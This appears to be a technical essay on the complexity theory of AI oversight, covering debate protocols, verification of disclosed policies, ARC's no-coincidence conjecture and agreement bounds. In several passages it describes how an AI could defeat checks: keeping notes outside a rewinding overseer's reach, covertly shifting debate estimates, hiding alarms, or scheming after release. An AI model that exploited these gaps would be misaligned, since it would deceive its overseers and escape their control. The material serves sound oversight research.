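In the refund dispute, each AI sees everything the other says. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) asked what changes when a debater doesn't see everything its opponent says. In their model, a polynomial-time referee passes messages between the debaters and may withhold some from either debater. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and may randomize.

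| Debaters | Claims the referee can decide |
|---|---|
| Both see everything | PSPACE |
| Both miss some information but have perfect recall | EXP |
| The side arguing "yes" has imperfect recall, the other has perfect recall | NEXP |
| The side arguing "no" has imperfect recall, the other has perfect recall | coNEXP |

The class coNEXP consists of the complements of the problems in NEXP. The original EXP result required the referee to be right only slightly more than half the time. Feige and Kilian later showed that if the referee must be right at least two thirds of the time, debates with many rounds still cover EXP, but debates with one round cover only PSPACE.

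These classes match the earlier results on game trees. A debate with polynomially many messages has a game tree of exponential size. The method for players with perfect recall runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree, so it takes exponential time here, which gives EXP. The NP-hardness of games with a forgetful player corresponds to NEXP.

An AI that can't remember earlier questions is easier to check because it can't adapt its lies to them. Suppose an AI claims that a board with 10⁶⁰ squares has a correct tiling. The overseer can't read the whole tiling, so she asks for the tile on one square and then for the tile on a neighbouring square. An AI that remembers the first question can invent a second tile that fits its first answer, but an AI that has forgotten it can be sure of passing only if it answers from a fixed, correct tiling.

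Two AIs that cannot confer are in the same position, even if they agreed on a strategy beforehand. A random check of neighbouring squares would usually miss a single fault, but the manager can require the AIs to answer from an encoded version of the tiling, in which any fault affects a large part of the code. In 1990 Babai, Fortnow and Lund used such an encoding to prove MIP = NEXP, the earlier result that multi-prover protocols can verify exactly the problems in NEXP.

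Separation therefore hinders planning but helps checking. When the manager and the AI had to answer such tiling questions themselves, finding their best pair of policies was NEXP-hard. When she puts the questions to two separated AIs, the same difficulty helps her, because they can reliably pass her checks only if a correct tiling exists. She can then use their answers to settle a question that she could never settle alone. The shop should let its AIs share information while they plan, and keep them apart while it checks their claims.

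One AI can be enough if the manager controls the computer it runs on. She saves its state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, analyse such protocols and warn that they are no longer sound if the AI can store notes somewhere the manager does not restore.

### A flaw that nobody can find

These theorems assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In the refund dispute, the critic could tell which half was wrong by adding up both. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes obfuscated arguments, in which both AIs know that the argument contains an error but neither can find it.

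One example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes. Suppose the proposer claims that this number has no prime factors other than itself. The proposer splits the possible factors into those below some number X and those above, and claims that neither range contains one. Both AIs can use a fast primality test to learn that the original claim is false. But to say which range contains a factor, the critic would need information that helps factor the number, and no known method can factor it in a reasonable time. If the critic guesses the wrong range, the debate moves to a true claim and the critic loses.

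Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because an honest AI could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. But people debating physics questions found less obvious versions. The judge can't just reject long arguments with many essential steps, because honest arguments can look the same. A dishonest critic can say that an honest argument probably has an error somewhere, just as an honest critic would say about a flawed one.

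If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that the judge can trust only claims in MA, a version of NP in which the checker may use randomness. MA falls far short of PSPACE. An AI may also know something from experience without having an argument a layperson could follow, as when a doctor recognizes a disease.

### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid obfuscation by requiring the proposer to write out its whole argument. Suppose the AI has reviewed a million retries according to written instructions, and some steps depend on whether a human would find a retry acceptable. The debate has three stages:

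1. The proposer writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic repeats the work and names a step that it thinks is wrong, or accepts the result.
3. The manager checks only that step.

The critic can find any error because each step is easy to check once the earlier steps are written down. If the work takes T steps and each question to a human has length l, an honest AI needs time of order T log T, whether it does the work or acts as the critic. The manager needs time of order l log T and a constant number of human judgements. The honest side wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The AI may also devise the plan itself, provided it can write a justification that people could check in full.

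People often disagree, so a second version treats each human answer as random. The proposer states the probability that a person would say yes, for example 3/4. Each AI then names a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers, keep only the fractional part, and record a "yes" if it is at most 3/4. The result is random if either AI chose its number at random. A critic who thinks the stated probability is wrong can stop the debate, and human raters then answer that question many times.

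The number of ratings depends on how sensitive the conclusion is to the stated probabilities. If changing every stated probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by at most Kδ, the number of ratings grows as K², so the protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. The published constants are also so large that even K = 1 requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed question. The theorem is therefore better evidence about how the number of ratings grows than about how many a real debate would need.

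*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that writing out every step can also be impossible because the human-checkable form of a computation may be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own form is short.

### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting claims into parts but no longer ask the critic to find the flaw. The critic only estimates probabilities:

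1. The proposer answers the question, and the critic states how likely it thinks a "yes" is.
2. The proposer splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The critic assigns probabilities to the possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. The proposer picks a subclaim and says whether the critic's probability for it is too high or too low.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue for d levels.
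6. A human judges the last subclaim.

The proposer says whether the critic's probability is too high or too low. It gains in proportion to the error if it is right and loses if the error is in the other direction. At intermediate levels, the protocol checks the critic's previous estimate against its new ones. At the last level, it checks the estimate against the human's judgement.

Suppose a false claim rests on ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. The critic gives each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. Whichever one the proposer picks is true nine times out of ten, which matches the critic's estimate, so the proposer can't expect to gain from obfuscation.

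But a dishonest critic could give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. Each estimate would be off by only 0.1, but together they could make the conclusion look false. The protocol therefore requires the argument to be ρ-stable, which means that changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten subclaims has ρ = 10.

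Now suppose the manager accepts a release if most of 91 test reports are favourable, and 60 are. The conclusion is wrong only if at least 15 of those 60 are false, so ρ = 60/15 = 4. If only 46 reports were favourable, one false report could change the result, and ρ would be 46.

If an honest proposer has a ρ-stable argument and can answer the argument's subclaims, it earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any critic. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ at each level, so a late success outweighs earlier losses. For every dishonest proposer, some critic keeps the proposer's average reward low, even if the argument is unstable. The protocol may therefore reject true claims that have only unstable arguments.

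The critic's program has size of order q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² and can consult the proposer's model at each step, where q is the number of subclaims, n is the length of the question, and η is the permitted error in the average reward. This size is manageable only if q is small. For 91 subclaims, the factor 2^(3q) is about 10⁸². The proof also uses the correct answers to construct the critic, so it doesn't give developers a way to build one. They would have to hope that training finds a good critic.

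The guarantee holds on average over many questions, and the critic's strategy may have to depend on the proposer's. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in the main theorem. A July 2026 revision corrected the error.

### Choosing a claim at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) achieves more with a simpler protocol. The proposer states an answer to every subclaim. The critic works out how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, and the proposer loses at once if the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it, until a human judges a claim at the lowest level.

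In the test example, the critic picks one of the 60 favourable reports at random, without needing to know which are false. If the conclusion is wrong, at least 15 of them are false, so the critic picks a false one with probability at least 1/4.

For other kinds of argument, a linear program finds the right probabilities. Let z be the list of the proposer's answers. Call a set of answers sensitive if reversing all of them would change the conclusion. The program gives each answer i a weight tᵢ ≥ 0, and minimizes the total weight subject to

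Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 for every sensitive set, where the sum runs over the answers in that set.

The minimum total weight, called the fractional block sensitivity, equals ρ. If the conclusion is wrong, the false answers form a sensitive set, so their weights sum to at least 1, out of a total of at most ρ. The critic picks answers in proportion to their weights, so it finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ. Each favourable test report has a weight of 1/15. Some other arguments have exponentially many sensitive sets, which could make the program hard to solve.

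Over d levels, the critic exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. If each claim branches into 91 reports at each of five levels, a full check would cover about 6.2 billion claims at the bottom. With ρ = 4, a single five-level debate exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/1,024, so repeating the debate about 4,700 times exposes it with 99 percent probability.

Honesty is now the best strategy for each side whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only as an oracle can do much better. For an argument with sensitivity ρ at every level, any reliable checker needs on the order of ρᵈ judgements, even with an honest critic's help. In long chains of essential steps, ρ equals the number of subclaims, so the checker has to examine nearly everything.

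### Without an honest critic

Debate needs at least one AI to argue for the truth, and two copies of a dishonest model might both fail to do so. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead uses a single prover and assumes that the conclusion is robust, meaning it stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

The AI first supplies all the human answers that its conclusion relies on, then uses an interactive proof to show that the conclusion follows from them. The interactive proof works because, with the answers supplied, the remaining computation contains no oracle. The manager then checks a random sample of the answers. If there are a million answers and the conclusion is robust to errors in 5 percent of them, a false conclusion requires more than 50,000 false answers. A random sample of 90 then has a 99 percent chance of including at least one false answer.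 The full protocol also checks that the AI asked the right questions, which is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers.

Guan and colleagues use rewinding to reduce the number of oracle queries the verifier makes. In an experiment with a simple image classifier as the oracle, their verifier made about 76 queries, while the largest computation made 67 million. Interaction seems essential because *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) proves that a written certificate that anyone can check cannot give the same assurance with so few queries, even for robust computations.

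| Protocol | Main assumption | Human judgements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | One honest AI, and an argument short enough to write out | Constant, or of order K² if answers are random |
| Prover-estimator debate | A ρ-stable argument with few subclaims at each level | One per debate, with about ρᵈ debates for a useful training signal |
| Debate with random choice | One honest AI, and sensitivity of at most ρ | About ρᵈ, times a logarithmic factor |
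| Single AI with spot checks | A conclusion that survives errors in a fraction ε of answers | Of order 1/ε |

No single-AI protocol can check every oracle computation with this little work. If the conclusion depends on every one of a million unpredictable answers, the manager has to check all of them.

### Which private knowledge the protocols can handle

These protocols work best when the AI's advantage is computation, as when the manager and the AI both have the code but only the AI has had time to explore a trillion cases. They also work for facts that the manager could look up in records she has no time to read in full, such as a year of logs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews experiments of this kind, in which debaters quote from a text that the judge hasn't seen. The manager must be able to trust the source, because the final lookup proves nothing if the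 AI can edit the log.

Debate can't settle facts that no one else can observe. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two AIs can argue about whether a coin landed heads, but the judge can't check because the coin is never revealed. Similarly, if an AI says that a bank employee told it about a delay in an unrecorded call, a second AI can only agree or disagree. A scoring rule may help if the delay shows up later.

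The theorems also assume that the honest AI can consult the same human judgement as the verifier, which in practice means predicting it accurately. If the AIs do not yet know the manager's private preferences θ, an honest proposer may predict her answer wrongly and lose, so debate does not replace assistance games.

Doubly-efficient debate only partly handles questions on which human judges disagree. If three quarters of raters find a retry acceptable, it can establish that proportion but not whether the majority is right. It is also vulnerable to systematic mistakes in human judgement, because a dishonest critic can search a million steps for one that people misjudge and make the outcome depend on it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate an oracle, here human judgement, that is wrong on some questions.

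An AI has some freedom in what it tells the judge even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can convey information about something other than the question under debate by shifting its probability estimates slightly, within the permitted error. The information conveyed in each round is small but can add up over a long debate. For example, an AI could win an honest argument about retries while steadily making the manager more suspicious of a competing supplier.

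The manager can check the AI's own plan only if the two AI debaters can run the AI's policy. They can then argue about what the policy does on a particular input, and the manager can settle the dispute by running it on that input. If she doesn't have the policy that will run tomorrow, a promise about tomorrow's behaviour is as hard to check as the unrevealed coin.

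## Program-analysis theorems: checking an AI's plan

Suppose the AI gives the manager the policy that will run tomorrow, so its plan is no longer private. A company that trains its own AI already has such a policy, because the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how it responds to every input. But the manager still has to work out what the policy will do, and how much computation this takes depends largely on the policy's form.

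### What a disclosed policy changes

Joint planning in a Dec-POMDP is hard because each side's best choices depend on the other's. Once the AI's policy is fixed, it becomes part of the overseer's environment. If the policy uses m memory states, the overseer faces a POMDP with |S|·m hidden states, each pairing a state of the world with a memory state of the AI. For each pair, she can look up what the AI will do and so calculate the probabilities of what happens next.

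Over a short horizon, disclosure therefore lowers the complexity from NEXP to PSPACE. This holds even if the AI remembers everything it has observed, provided its policy is a program that needs only polynomial memory. The branch-by-branch search for POMDPs can then run the program on one history at a time. The worst case is still PSPACE-hard, as it is for POMDPs in general. If the overseer can see both the state of the world and the AI's memory state, her problem is an MDP and is tractable.

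The overseer avoids this computation only if the AI has a good policy to disclose, and some good policies are too long to disclose. In the tiling game, the AI's half of the plan is a tiling of 10⁶⁰ squares. If every Dec-POMDP had an optimal plan in which the AI's half was a short program that used modest memory, a computer could guess the program and check it in polynomial memory. NEXP would then equal PSPACE, which few theorists believe.

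Knowing the AI's policy also helps the manager interpret what she sees. Emmons and colleagues proved that a human who knows the AI's policy and the rules of a partially observable assistance game can form calibrated beliefs about the world, even if the AI interferes with her observations. Beliefs are calibrated if events that she considers 20 percent likely happen 20 percent of the time. If the AI changes its policy between rounds, she also needs to know its starting policy and its update rule. If she doesn't know the policy, a calibrated prior over possible policies is enough.

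Suppose an alarm goes off on one day in ten, and the AI either reports every alarm or hides every alarm. The manager's prior probability that it hides them is 0.2. On a day without a report, the probability that there was an alarm is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1) ≈ 0.02.

If she knew the policy, her answer would be 0 for an AI that reports alarms and 0.1 for one that hides them. The 0.02 figure is only as reliable as the prior, and she may have no record of similar AIs to estimate that prior from.

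### Plans with few steps

Suppose the AI discloses a rule for failed charges that has two steps, "wait" and "retry". It starts by waiting. Half the time the bank then confirms the original charge, which closes the case, and otherwise the AI retries. A retry succeeds cleanly with probability 0.5, charges the customer twice with probability 0.1, and fails with probability 0.4, in which case the AI waits again. Let w and r be the probabilities that the case ends in a double charge, starting from "wait" and "retry". Then

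w = 0.5r,
r = 0.1 + 0.4w.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives r = 0.125 and w = 0.0625, so one failed charge in sixteen leads to a double charge. The manager needs only two equations to work this out, even though the rule can loop any number of times.

In general, there is one equation for each pair of a plan step and a state of the world. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) used this pairing to classify many kinds of plan. If the world model is a table of states, evaluating a plan is complete for PL, a class inside P whose problems suit parallel computers.

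A plan that leaves some choices open is harder to check. If the AI lists ten steps without committing to an order, there are 3,628,800 possible orders. Littman and colleagues proved that deciding whether every permitted order is likely enough to succeed is coNP-complete, even with a table of states. The manager should ask the AI to commit to an order before she reviews the plan, though it may have good reasons to leave the order open.

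### Compact descriptions

The same method would need at least a trillion equations for the payment system with forty on-off settings. Littman and colleagues found that when a compact description replaces the table, evaluating a plan is PP-complete if the plan has no loops and PSPACE-complete if it does. *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (2011) shows that evaluating a compact policy over a short horizon is PP-hard even if the policy can use the whole state, so hidden facts don't cause the difficulty.

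Other details of the disclosure also matter. *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* reports that the difficulty can even depend on the number of actions relative to the number of states. An earlier survey, *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997), found that such cases fall into complexity classes ranging from some inside P to exponential space.

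PP-hardness concerns exact thresholds, but the manager can often settle for an estimate. If a plan has no loops, she can simulate it 10,000 times and usually estimate its success rate to within one percentage point. But simulation often misses rare events. If the AI would switch off the alarm in one run in a billion, a million simulated runs have only about a one in a thousand chance of including such a run. If the plan has loops, even a single run may take exponentially many steps.

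### Neural networks

Most current AIs are neural networks, which do not come with a list of steps. One common building block is the ReLU, a unit that outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is "on") and 0 otherwise (it is "off"). Consider a network that takes two numbers x and y between 0 and 1, computes max(0, x − y) and max(0, y − x), and adds the results. The manager can find out whether the output can exceed 1 by considering which units are on. If only the first is on, the output is x − y, and if only the second is on, it is y − x, both of which are at most 1. The units cannot both be on, and if both are off the output is 0, so the output never exceeds 1.

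A ReLU network is linear once you fix which units are on, so a linear program can settle each case, but n units have up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some input in a given range produces a forbidden output is NP-complete. Their algorithm, Reluplex, skips many cases, and they tested it on networks with 300 ReLUs from a collision-avoidance system for drones. Verifiers have since improved, but traditional verification does not scale to the most powerful systems. This limitation motivates *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), in which one neural network queries another.

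Even a fast verifier would need a property stated in terms of the network's inputs and outputs. "The output is at most 1" is easy to state this way, but nobody knows how to write "the AI never misleads the manager about an alarm" as a formula over the numbers that enter and leave a language model.

A single bad input proves that a neural network violates a safety property, but proving that no such input exists takes a longer proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes a verifier that records its case analysis as a tree. A separate program then confirms with simple arithmetic that every branch rules out a violation. This check is much simpler than the original search, and it catches mistakes that rounding errors cause in the verifier. But the tree may be enormous, and unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short proof of safety in any format.

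Once the manager has thoroughly checked one version of a policy, she could accept any later version that behaves identically. She can confirm this at once if the files are the same, but if the AI has rewritten the policy, the comparison can be as hard as the original check. Deciding whether two logic circuits always give the same output is coNP-complete. Jordan (2013) notes this in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* and extends the result to circuits that never discard information.

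### Arbitrary programs

If the policy can be any program, no general checker exists. Rice's theorem, proved by Henry Rice in the early 1950s, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it.

To see why, take any program M and an AI that runs M for one more step each day. If M has stopped, the AI switches off the alarm, and otherwise it reports alarms as usual. This AI will eventually switch off the alarm if and only if M stops. An algorithm that could always predict whether an AI will ever switch off the alarm could therefore decide whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

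Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. They propose making alignment a property of the architecture instead. Developers would build AIs only from a finite set of operations that they had proved to be aligned, and would ensure that every AI eventually halts.

Rice's theorem is a weaker obstacle than it may seem, because the manager doesn't need a method that works for every program and can refuse any program she can't check. A network of fixed size with a maximum input length also always finishes, so a checker could in principle try every input. But a vocabulary of 100,000 words and word fragments allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ inputs that are 1,000 pieces long, which is too many to try in practice.

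For the same reason, guaranteeing that an AI halts does little by itself to make it easier to check. The AI that runs M finishes its work every day, but its long-term behaviour is still undecidable. Fixed limits on total running time and input length would make the question decidable, but ReLU networks already meet such limits and are still hard to check.

The proposal therefore depends mostly on the aligned operations, but operations that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination. One operation might give every alarm the same wording, and another might delete repeated messages. Each is harmless alone, but together they hide every alarm after the first. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* raises the same problem for analysing a network one neuron at a time. Deception can arise from how neurons interact, even though no single neuron can be deceptive.

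| What the manager receives | What she wants to know | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Plan and a table of states | Is success likely enough? | PL-complete, so polynomial time |
| Plan with the order left open, and a table of states | Is success likely enough in every order? | coNP-complete |
| Plan without loops, and a compact model | Is success likely enough? | PP-complete |
| Plan with loops, and a compact model | Is success likely enough? | PSPACE-complete |
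| ReLU network | Does any input in a given range cause a forbidden output? | NP-complete |
| Arbitrary program | Does its behaviour have a given nontrivial property? | Undecidable |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviours also escape every efficient test, even if the overseer has the complete network.

### Could a short explanation be enough?

So far the manager has received the policy without an explanation. Supplying one might reduce the computation needed to check the network, and for some small networks it does. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks trained on simple algebraic operations, such as adding hours on a clock. A verifier reads a network's weights and a proposed interpretation, and returns an accuracy that the network is certain to reach. Without an interpretation, the verifier can only run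 every input or return the useless guarantee of 0. A good interpretation gives a better guarantee with less computation. The verifier has to be sound, so it cannot just accept an accuracy figure stated in the interpretation.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has asked whether such explanations exist much more widely. *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) sets out ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture, which dates from 2023. The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason.

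The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into a string of the same length and never turn two different strings into the same one. A circuit has property P if it never turns a string ending in n zeros into another string ending in n zeros or leaves such a string unchanged. For n = 10, about a million strings end in ten zeros. A random circuit should turn about 1,024 of them, or one in 1,024, into strings that also end in ten zeros. The probability that it does this for none of them is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P should therefore have some special structure. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has the property because it turns the ten zeros into ten ones.

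According to the conjecture, there is a polynomial-time verifier V that reads a circuit and an explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with property P, some explanation of polynomial length makes V accept.
- For 99 percent of random circuits, no explanation makes V accept.

If the second condition covered every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers do not believe. The weaker condition lets V accept evidence that falls short of proof. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ cases matter, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of violating P, so the circuit has the property with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent. V can accept all circuits of this kind, even though most of them lack the property.

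This weakness matters if the AI may be hostile. The conjecture limits V's mistakes on random circuits, but an AI trying to deceive the manager would not choose its policy at random. It could look for a policy that has the kind of structure V accepts but switches off the alarm on a single input. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a more modest use of explanations. An algorithm would read a list of arguments about a circuit, much as a proof checker reads a proof, but return an estimate of how often the circuit accepts its input.

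### Is the conjecture true?

ARC's researchers sampled small circuits with property P and found an obvious reason for it in each one. They have no comparable evidence for large circuits. A critic commenting on *A computational no-coincidence principle* argued that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than the calculation that establishes them. Gödel's speed-up theorem, for instance, implies that some short true statements have only astronomically long proofs. ARC's researchers replied that an explanation need not be a proof, and that property P is too unlikely for even one circuit to have it by chance. The critic answered that any system of informal arguments would have gaps of its own. One of the ARC researchers acknowledged that many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

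*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* also leans towards the conjecture being false, but notes that a disproof would show that P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, so nobody has refuted the conjecture. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights and take no position on whether it is true. They first show that the wide random networks that behave like random functions are those whose units output zero on average when their input follows a standard normal distribution. Ordinary ReLUs don't meet this condition, and a deep network of them gives nearly the same output for different inputs. Tanh units meet it because their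 outputs are symmetric around zero.

In their version, the coincidence is that no input of n values, each 1 or −1, makes all n outputs negative. As stated, this is not rare enough. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs has a 2⁻ⁿ probability of giving only negative outputs, so about 37 percent of random networks would have the property by chance if the outputs were independent. Considering only half of the outputs would make it rare enough. A larger gap remains between random networks and the trained networks that an overseer has to check.

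Explanations may also leave out what the overseer most needs to know. ARC wants to explain why a trained network performs well on its training data. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether such an explanation would reveal scheming, where an AI secretly pursues its own goals, since scheming may not affect training performance. If the AI plans to switch off the alarm only after release, a complete explanation of its training performance could omit the plan.

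The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now hopes to give the overseer more than the finished network, which can in the worst case conceal how it works. ARC proposes to monitor training and record each structure as it forms. An estimator would use these records to calculate how often the network will fail catastrophically, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) set the goal of understanding a network's outputs better than is possible by random sampling. ARC has since reached this goal for the average output of simple networks, when the error is averaged over random weights. But it does not yet fully understand any nontrivial case of using recorded structure to improve estimates, and describes continued failure to find one as "a huge red flag".

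## Communication lower bounds: how much the two sides must say

Two parties with unlimited computing power may still be unable to settle a question, because doing so would take too many messages. Communication complexity counts the bits that the parties must exchange and ignores how much they compute.

Suppose the AI has a private list of the combinations of payment settings that are technically sound, the manager has a private list of those she would accept, and they want to know whether any combination is on both. For the system with forty on-off settings, each list takes up about 137 gigabytes at one bit per combination. This is the disjointness problem, which *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) uses as a starting point for other lower bounds. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992, as did Razborov, that the number of bits the two sides must exchange grows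 in proportion to the length of the lists, even if they may toss coins and occasionally be wrong. A faster computer doesn't reduce this number, because the AI cannot compute a list that only the manager has.

### Agreeing without sharing the evidence

Some questions need far less communication. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people start with the same prior probabilities and then learn different things, their current estimates of an event's probability must be equal if those estimates are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that both know the estimates, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

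Two parties can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's example, a charge has failed for one of four equally likely reasons, and the customer has paid if the reason is 1 or 4. The AI can tell only whether the reason is one of the first two or one of the last two. The manager can tell only whether it is 4. The true reason is 1, so the AI's estimate that the customer has paid is 1/2 and the manager's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But the manager cannot be sure that the AI knows her estimate, because if the reason were 3, the AI could not rule out 4.

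The manager and the AI can reach the same estimate by telling each other their estimates, without describing any evidence. Once the manager announces 1/3, the AI can rule out reason 4. If the reason were 3, the AI would now announce 0. The AI repeats 1/2 instead, so the manager rules out reason 3 and raises her own estimate to 1/2.

To prove the theorem, let C be the set of possibilities that common knowledge leaves open. C splits into groups that the AI can tell apart, and its estimate is the same number p in every group, so the event has probability p in C as a whole. C also splits into groups that the manager can tell apart, and her estimate is q in every group, so the event has probability q in C. Therefore p = q.

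Aumann did not ask how long the conversation would take. In 2005, Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, proved that if two parties with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1, they will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. With ε = δ = 0.1, that is 1,000 messages, whether the AI has read one page of logs or a year of them.

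The argument tracks the average square of the estimates. Suppose the AI announces a, and the manager combines it with what she knows to reach a new estimate b. Given a, the average of b must be a, since the AI's estimate already averages over everything she might know. It follows that

E[b²] = E[a²] + E[(b − a)²].

As long as the two parties still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². Each message therefore raises the average square, which can never exceed 1, by more than δε². Two-bit messages meaning "high", "medium" or "low" can replace exact numbers, though the constant is then larger.

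The step from a to b also shows how much these parties differ from ordinary people. If the manager announces 5 percent and the AI replies with 90 percent, the AI should expect her next estimate to be 90 percent on average.

Agreement takes so little communication because the agreed estimate need not be informative. Suppose a patch is safe only if a fact the AI knows matches a fact the manager knows, and each fact is equally likely to be true or false. Both estimate the chance of safety at 1/2, so they agree before anyone speaks, although a single bit from either would let the other tell whether the patch is safe. The parties would typically have to exchange on the order of n bits to estimate an arbitrary function of two n-bit records to within 0.1 of its true value. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

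The theorems also assume honest announcements and a common prior. An AI trained on millions of documents and a manager with ten years in retail have no obvious reason to share a prior.

### Many tasks, many parties and no common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, drops the common prior and treats alignment itself as an agreement problem. There are N agents, some human and some AI, and M tasks. Task j has a set of at most D possible states and an objective fⱼ that gives each state a score between 0 and 1. The objectives might be honesty, harmlessness and respect for privacy. Each agent has its own prior over the states and its own private information. After exchanging messages, every pair of agents i and k must satisfy

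Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ ε) > 1 − δ

for every task j, where Eᵢ[fⱼ] is agent i's expected score given everything it then knows.

Nayebi proved that this takes at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

messages. For each task, the agents first talk until their beliefs fit some common prior, and then follow Aaronson's method. While they disagree, every batch of about N messages lets at least one agent rule something out. Each agent can do so fewer than D times, so the first stage takes on the order of N²D messages.

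Nayebi (2025) notes in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* that the bound for one task and two agents is on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). For the payment system with forty settings, D is about 1.1 trillion, while with ε = δ = 0.1 the second term is only 10,000. Ignoring constants, a manager and an AI exchanging one message per second would take about 35,000 years to finish.

This bound shows how many messages are enough, and fewer may do. The lower bound that covers every possible protocol is on the order of

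MN² log(1/ε)

bits, which does not depend on D at all. For the manager and the AI it comes to about 13 bits. Nayebi proved a lower bound that does grow with D, on the order of MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)), but only for a narrower class of protocols. These build a common prior in a prescribed way, and each bit may change the relative likelihood of any two states by at most a constant factor. Here ν measures how far apart the priors are. If the two sides' priors have ν = 0.4, such a protocol needs nearly 2 trillion bits. Whether some other kind of protocol could do much better is not settled by either result.

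The lower bound grows with M, the number of objectives, under every protocol, and Nayebi concludes from this that nobody can feasibly encode all human values. With five objectives, two agents and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 66 bits. With a separate objective for each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations of settings, it is about 15 trillion bits. Because the bound is linear in M, it becomes exponential if human values amount to exponentially many unrelated objectives, but the theorem assumes the number of objectives and does not prove it.

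### Agents who must also compute

So far the agents could form perfect estimates instantly. Nayebi also studies agents that can only compute the score of a given state and draw random samples from one another's beliefs. These agents try to imitate ideal reasoners closely enough that an outside judge could hardly tell the difference. The time bound for them is exponential in D, which may itself be exponential in the length of the problem's description.

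Even with a common prior, one task, two agents and the very lenient settings ε = δ = 1/2, Nayebi's formula gives about 10^(10^13.28) samples and evaluations, a number with about 19 trillion digits. This is a loose upper bound for one procedure. Its exponent includes the factor N²¹, about 2 million for two agents, to allow for the worst possible communication network. Aaronson's earlier bound for two agents with a common prior is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is far smaller but still impractical.

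The difficulty also seems to come from imitating ideal reasoners rather than from reaching agreement. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) shows how to reach agreement in polynomial time without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

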